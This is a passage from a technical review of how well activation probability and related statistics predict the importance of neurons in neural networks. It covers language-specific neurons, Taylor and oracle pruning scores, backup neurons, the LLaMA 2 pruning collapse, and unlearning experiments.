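| Also suppress the original language's neurons | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| Suppress, but replace the target activations instead of adding | 35.7% | 42.8% |

The figures are the share of answers in the intended language. The model was easier to steer into languages such as Chinese and German than into languages that were probably rarer in its training data. These results are good evidence that the neurons LAPE selects carry information about the output language.

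They are weaker evidence that the model depends on those neurons. If two neurons promote Japanese words and either one is enough, removing one has no effect, but doubling its activation can still make Japanese more likely. Gurgurov and colleagues also tested removal on its own. Without its English neurons, Llama answered a few English questions in Spanish, French or Russian.

Making a model write in a language is also different from making it better at tasks in that language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal, Sen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on tasks in English and tested them in languages such as Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. They hoped that changing the neurons for the test language would improve the results.

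They objected to LAPE's rule of counting only positive values, since negative ones may also carry information. Their alternative counts an activation only if it is above a 90th-percentile threshold. As printed, the formula takes the percentile from the same neuron's activations in the same language, which would give every neuron a score of about 10% by definition. A single threshold for all neurons would avoid that problem, but it would usually be above zero, so the method would favour strong positive activations and still leave out the negative values that prompted the objection.

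Neither way of choosing neurons helped consistently. In one task, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Setting LAPE's neurons to their average activation for the test language changed Llama's accuracy from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. Fine-tuning the language neurons didn't help either, and random neurons gave similar results. Gurgurov and colleagues got modest improvements on several tasks. They attribute the difference to adding activations instead of replacing them, testing more languages, and not training the models on English tasks first.

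Mondal and colleagues also conclude that setting language neurons to zero raises perplexity without doing much harm to task performance. This is true of the sentence task, where Llama lost at most 1.5 points, but it doesn't fit their results on a second task, in which the models had to find the answer to a question in a passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

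| Model and language | No change | LAPE neurons set to zero | 90th-percentile neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 55 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 13 | 39 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 | 22 | 33 |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 14 | 48 |

Here LAPE's neurons clearly mattered, and much more than those chosen with the higher threshold. The sentence task requires only a choice among three labels, whereas the second task requires the model to write its answer in the test language. LAPE's neurons therefore seem to matter more for producing text in a language than for understanding it. This could also explain why Tang and colleagues found large effects on perplexity and Le and Li found almost none on multiple-choice tests, although it doesn't explain Le and Li's open-ended results.

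## How well activation probability predicts the effect of removing a neuron

The direct way to test activation probability is to remove neurons one at a time, record the change in loss, and check whether the neurons that fire most often have the largest effects. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) makes this comparison for two image classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet. Pochinkov and Schoots later compared I_freq with three other statistics in language models, but removed neurons in large groups and didn't measure each neuron's effect.

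### The oracle ranking

A feature map consists of the outputs of one convolutional neuron at every position in an image. Molchanov and colleagues set each feature map to zero in turn and used the training images to measure the effect of removing it. They call the resulting ranking the oracle because it uses the measured effects, which other scores are meant to predict with less computation.

VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, so finding the best set to remove would mean comparing 2⁴²²⁴ sets, which is impossible. The oracle instead removes each map alone and ranks the maps by the effect, which takes 4,224 passes through the data. This ranking can't show the effect of removing several maps together.

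In a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise 200 bird species, removing a map often had almost no effect on the loss. In a few cases it raised the loss a great deal, and in some it lowered the loss slightly. The loss on the training images was only 0.0046 before removal, so no removal could have lowered it by more than that.

Molchanov and colleagues found that the network stayed more accurate when they started by removing the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction, rather than those whose removal lowered it. Removing several maps together could raise the loss even if removing each one alone lowered it. They therefore used the absolute change in loss as the standard for judging scores that take less computation.

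### Activation times gradient

The Taylor score estimates the oracle with the same product of activation and gradient that Yamamoto and colleagues use, but for the loss instead of the probability of the right answer. If h is a neuron's activation on one input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, removing the neuron changes its activation by −h, so

change in loss ≈ −h·g

For example, if h is 2 and g is −0.05, removing the neuron raises the loss by about 0.1. The Taylor score is the absolute value of this estimate, |h·g|, averaged over the inputs. For a feature map, Molchanov and colleagues average h·g over the positions in each image before taking the absolute value. Scoring every map takes one forward pass and one backward pass per batch of images.

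Without the absolute value, the score would be nearly useless, because removing a map from a trained network raises the loss on some images and lowers it on others, and the estimates average out to about zero. Their spread is still informative. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, the average of (h·g)² roughly equals the curvature of the average loss as the neuron's output shrinks. Half of that average then approximates the removal effect, which fits the earlier argument that the effect grows with the square of a neuron's contribution.

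For a ReLU neuron, the Taylor score has activation probability as one of its factors:

Taylor score = activation probability × average of |h·g| when the neuron fires

Suppose one neuron fires on 10% of tokens with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.001, and another fires on 1% with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.05. Activation probability and mean absolute activation are both ten times higher for the first neuron. But the second neuron's Taylor score is five times higher (0.001 versus 0.0002), because the loss is much more sensitive to its activation.

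### Correlations with the oracle

Molchanov and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each score's ranking matched the oracle's. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They describe APoZ as the share of outputs above zero, so a positive correlation means that maps that are active more often tend to matter more.

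In each cell of the table, the first number is the correlation within layers, and the second is the correlation across all layers after adjusting for differences in scale. Flowers and birds are narrow tasks to which the networks were adapted, while ImageNet is the broad set of photographs on which AlexNet was originally trained.

| Network and task | Size of weights | APoZ | Mean activation | Taylor score |
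|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.70 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 / 0.33 | 0.35 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 / 0.44 | −0.06 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.58 / 0.55 |

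Within layers, APoZ did worse than mean activation in all five cases, and mean activation did worse than the Taylor score. We would expect this order because APoZ measures only how often a neuron is active, mean activation also includes how strongly it is active, and the Taylor score adds how sensitive the loss is to its activation.

Activation probability still predicted the effect of removal moderately well on the four narrow tasks, but on ImageNet it had no predictive value within layers, and mean activation was hardly better. One possible explanation is that adapting a network to flowers or birds leaves it with feature maps that the new task doesn't need, and many of these stop activating. A network doing its original task may have fewer such maps. If so, activation probability should work better for reducing a model to one narrow skill than for pruning a general-purpose model, but five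 comparisons on two old image networks can't establish that.

The results also varied widely between layers. In VGG-16 on birds, the correlation for APoZ ranged from 0.10 in the fourth convolutional layer to 0.65 in the last, one of the layers that Hu and colleagues trimmed. The Taylor score's correlation was between 0.54 and 0.95 in every layer.

APoZ is easier to compare across maps from different layers because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the typical size of a Taylor score changes with depth. Without adjustment for scale, the Taylor score's correlation across layers was only 0.02 to 0.37, and APoZ did better in three of the five cases. Dividing each score by the root of the sum of squared scores in its layer put the Taylor score ahead in all five.

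A rank correlation gives no extra weight to the most damaging mistakes. Swapping two unimportant maps does no harm, but placing a critical map near the bottom of the ranking could ruin the network, even though one such error barely changes the correlation. However, pruning only requires identifying the least important maps, and activation may be more useful for that. Among the 10% of maps in VGG-16 with the lowest Taylor scores, activation size tracked the Taylor score much more closely than gradient size did.

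Later work on image networks kept the gradient and refined the method. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) again found very high correlations between Taylor scores and the oracle, in the classifier ResNet-18. But for one group of layers, the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.28 when the researchers measured the score before a step that rescales the activations instead of after it.

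### Four statistics compared in language models

Pochinkov and Schoots tested activation probability on the feed-forward neurons of four language models: OPT-1.3B, Galactica-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B and RoBERTa-355M. They used the forget/retain ratio to target code while sparing general text, and measured importance with I_freq, I_abs, I_rms or I_std. They removed 2% of the neurons in each of 50 steps.

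After every step, they measured how much accuracy the model had lost on code and on general text. A model that had lost 50 percentage points on code and 10 on general text would have a gap of 40. They judged each statistic by the largest gap at any step. The gap must shrink towards the end, because by the fiftieth step no feed-forward neurons are left and the model is bad at both.

The choice of statistic mattered little for OPT but substantially for Galactica. I_abs performed well most reliably across the models and both feed-forward and attention neurons, so Pochinkov and Schoots used it in their other experiments. With I_abs, the largest gap for feed-forward neurons was 59.6 points in OPT, 58.3 in RoBERTa, 52.4 in Galactica and 46.2 in Pythia.

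The result for OPT is less favourable to activation probability than it looks. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so for each of them

ratio of I_abs = ratio of activation probabilities × ratio of strengths when firing

Suppose a neuron fires on 8% of code tokens and 2% of prose tokens. If its average activation when firing is 3 on both, its code-to-prose ratio is 4 by either measure. So I_freq and I_abs will choose similar neurons whenever each neuron fires about as strongly on code as on prose, even if some neurons fire a hundred times more strongly than others. Ordinary pruning compares different neurons on the same text, so these differences in strength don't cancel. The agreement in OPT is therefore not evidence that frequency would work as well as strength for this kind of pruning.

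Galactica uses GELU, so I_freq leaves out its neurons' negative activations. This could be why the choice of statistic mattered more. But Galactica also has different training data from OPT and no bias terms, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Pochinkov and Schoots also reversed the task, trying to remove general text ability and keep code. The statistics ranked differently in this test. I_abs was no longer the best for feed-forward neurons, although it was still the most consistent overall, and some of the methods for attention neurons did worse than removing neurons at random. The reversed test also used a more lenient measure of accuracy, which ignored the 50 most common tokens and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten. The change in measure, as well as the change in task, may have affected the ranking.

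The experiment shows that activation probability can help select a group of neurons for removal, at least when researchers compare two kinds of text. It doesn't show how well the measure predicts the effect of removing any particular neuron, because Pochinkov and Schoots removed thousands at a time and measured only the total damage.

### Backup neurons

Activation statistics also can't identify backup neurons, which take over a task when other neurons are removed. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their statistics after every step partly for this reason, but they also tried removing neurons in a single step, using only the intact model's activations. In the early stages, this worked about as well as pruning gradually. In the later stages, accuracy on code sometimes rose as they removed more neurons, which shouldn't happen if each neuron contributes separately to the skill.

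One way a backup neuron can mislead a ranking by frequency is by working alongside the main neuron. Both then fire on the same tokens and have nearly the same activation probability, so they sit next to each other in the ranking, and a cut-off will usually keep both or remove both. Take, for example, the hypothetical neuron that fires after opening brackets and its twin. An oracle recalculated after removing one would show that the model now depends on the other, but the other's activation probability would stay the same.

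A backup neuron in a later layer could instead be silent until the main neuron's signal is missing. Its activation probability in the intact model would be zero, and removing it alone would do no harm, but removing it together with the main neuron could do a lot of harm. Recalculating activation probability after removing the main neuron would show the backup starting to fire, so gradual pruning helps in this case.

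*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of neurons that perform a function together. The researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly had high values of activation times gradient on the same prompts. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model predict words that begin with a vowel after "an".

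Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of removing neurons with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. On prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers (the six plus four other generally important ones) gave a median of only 0.053. Yet removing any one of the six did almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

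The example shows a problem with every measure of a single neuron's importance, including the removal effect. Each of the six neurons has a removal effect near zero, but together they control the prediction. If they fire mainly after "an", which makes up well under 1% of English text, they also have low activation probabilities. Ranking neurons by either activation probability or single removal effects would then wrongly suggest that all six can be removed.

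### Importance within a group

One solution is to measure a neuron's effect many times, with different sets of other neurons already missing. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, do this with the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. A neuron's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to performance across all combinations of the other neurons. Losing both the invented neuron and its twin raises the average loss by about 0.012. They would share this increase equally, giving each a Shapley value of 0.006, about thirty times the effect of removing it alone.

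Dixit and colleagues calculated Shapley values for a small network with 200 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. When the network had been trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest values reduced its accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, accuracy fell only to 50%, because the work was spread over more neurons.

The size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value in networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons trained without the penalty, but a high correlation in networks trained with it. Dixit and colleagues didn't test activation probability, but it too could predict a neuron's importance well in one network and poorly in another with the same design.

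Shapley values take far more computation than single removals, so they aren't a practical replacement for activation statistics in a large model. Measuring groups of neurons takes less computation. In the groups of 100 that Mishra studied, removing the whole group typically had an effect only about a tenth as large as the sum of the members' individual effects, so most of the individual effects must have cancelled out.

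### Critical neurons and the LLaMA 2 collapse

Averages over many neurons can hide a few that a model needs. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports a mean-ablation study of Pythia models on 25,088 tokens of web text. Replacing most neurons' activations with their averages hardly changed the loss, but a small group had large effects, particularly on rare tokens. A neuron that helps only with rare tokens needs to fire only rarely, so it could easily have a large effect on those tokens despite a low activation probability.

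Pochinkov and Schoots found a more dramatic case when they tried to make LLaMA 2 7B produce fewer toxic comments. In each step, they removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons (about 1,760) and 0.5% of the attention neurons. The first step reduced the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero. Perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

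After the second step, accuracy on MMLU was 0% and perplexity was above 100,000. Both are worse than guessing, since random answers would get about 25% on MMLU and choosing evenly among LLaMA 2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000. The model had presumably stopped producing recognisable answers and was assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

This collapse came from removing neurons chosen by mean absolute activation (I_abs), the default statistic for feed-forward neurons, not by activation probability. Pochinkov and Schoots ranked neurons by the ratio of their I_abs on toxic comments to their I_abs on civil ones. I_abs had been the most reliable statistic in the four-model comparison, but ranking by this ratio still led them to remove neurons that the model needed for everything.

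They saw no collapse when they removed only attention neurons, so they attribute the collapse to "critical" feed-forward neurons. They suspect that these neurons have very large activations and interact with layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before the next layer reads it. Removing a very large contribution would change the scale of everything else in the vector. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that removing one direction from the output of an early feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B severely damaged the model.

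Activation probability would be no more reliable than I_abs when the texts being compared differ in length. Suppose a critical neuron fires only on the first token of each text, with an activation of 500. If toxic comments average 40 tokens and civil ones average 60, the neuron's activation probability is 2.5% on toxic text and 1.7% on civil text, and its I_abs is 12.5 and 8.3. Both measures are 1.5 times higher on toxic text, so the neuron looks selective for toxic language even though it responds only to the start of a text.

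Pochinkov and Schoots also tried adding the removed neurons' average contributions back as a constant, but this didn't work well in early tests on attention neurons.

### Recent scores based on strength

Most recent methods for pruning feed-forward neurons use the strength of activations, gradients or both. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies of neuron removal discussed here tests activation probability alone. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026), for example, adds up each neuron's activation magnitudes after adjusting for the overall size of each token's activations. Kavuri and colleagues compared their method with seven simple scores, which included activation magnitude and the length of the output vector but not activation probability. The closest recent tests are the comparisons that prune whole experts by how often the router uses them, and Le and Li's removal of neurons that LAPE had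 selected based on their activation probabilities in different languages.

*GLASS* (Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues, 2025) compares strength with a loss-based score. Its method keeps half of a model's feed-forward neurons while the model answers a prompt. It ranks the neurons by their average strength on the prompt and by a general score calculated in advance, then averages the two ranks. The general score is either the neuron's average strength, adjusted for the size of each token's activations, or the average absolute value of its activation times its gradient, which is the Taylor score for a single neuron.

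The general scores were calculated on Wikipedia articles and on text that the model wrote from an empty prompt. The table shows how far the pruned model's predictions diverged from the full model's on instructions that call for long answers, so lower numbers are better.

| Model | Prompt ranking only | Strength, Wikipedia | Taylor score, Wikipedia | Strength, model's own text | Taylor score, model's own text |
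|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.683 | 0.600 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.943 | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.762 | 0.759 |

The Taylor score did better than strength in all three models, but the choice of text mattered more than the choice of score. In a larger comparison of ten models, all using the model's own text, the Taylor score had the lower divergence in all but two, both small Gemma models designed so that parts of them can run separately. When Sattarifard and colleagues kept only a tenth of the neurons, however, strength did better in Llama and Mistral. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it is less reliable when most of a layer is missing.

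These results probably understate the difference between the two scores, because half of the final ranking is the same in both versions. Using only the general score, which ignores the prompt, gave a perplexity of 5.66 in Gemma and 6.37 in Mistral, worse than the 3.70 and 5.01 for the prompt ranking alone. A neuron's activation probability over a large collection of text is also a fixed score, so it can't show which neurons matter for a particular prompt.

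Sattarifard and colleagues use "oracle" to mean the half of the neurons with the strongest activations while the model writes its answer, which differs from how Molchanov and colleagues use the word. Combining the two rankings brought the chosen neurons closer to this set. This shows that the method predicts future activity well, but not that removing the most active neurons has the largest effect.

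A loss-based score can also fail badly if the researcher measures the loss on the wrong tokens. Mishra scored attention heads by how much removing each one raised the loss on the final answer to a mathematics problem. The models had already stated the answer in their reasoning, so they could copy it with almost no loss, and the scores contained little information. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one head received 97% of the total importance. Pruning by these scores left the model's accuracy 27.6 percentage points lower than pruning by scores based on the loss on the reasoning.

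### Removing the neurons for a task

Removing the highest-ranked neurons is a good test of whether a score measures importance. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* did this with models specialised in mathematics or code, ranking neurons by how much stronger their activations were on the model's own task than on ordinary questions and conversation. Removing the top 5% brought the models close to failure, and removing about 10% reduced their accuracy on the task to zero. Their performance on the other tasks stayed relatively stable.

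Removing the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons did far less damage. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fell from 94.47% to 92.19%, and the code model of the same size fell from 85.37% to 79.27%. This is strong evidence that differences in activation strength can identify a group of neurons that a task depends on. Firing frequency might identify many of the same neurons, but the study didn't test this.

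The ranking was still wrong for some neurons. A neuron with an average strength of 0.5 on the task and 0.8 on other text gets the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4 if their activations vary equally, so the two rank as equally dispensable even though the first is five times as active on the task. The researchers think that losing neurons like the first explains why accuracy fell faster as they pruned more. A ratio of the two averages would have separated these neurons, but it would not have reflected how active either one was overall.

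Accuracy also didn't reflect all of the damage. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved most of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in repetition or failed to stop properly. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Whether a score appears to predict the effect of removal well could therefore depend on how that effect is measured.

Unlearning is a harder test, because someone may try to restore the skill by training the model again. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report, covers hundreds of small experiments run over eight months. Its list of failed methods includes ablating neurons that are active on the text to forget and inactive on the text to retain. The list also includes removing individual weights by importance, although this worked much better, which the report attributes to its finer detail.

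They found that nothing identified the weights to change as well as backpropagation, which calculates gradients. Their best method uses gradients from both kinds of text and changes a weight only when the two gradients have the same sign.

These failures don't contradict Pochinkov and Schoots, who measured what a model could do immediately after pruning. They didn't test how easily retraining would restore the skill because they thought it would take too many resources. In the progress report, almost every method raised the loss on the text the model was meant to forget, but brief training usually brought the skill back. So removing the most active neurons can have a large effect on a model's performance while leaving most of what the model needs to relearn the task.
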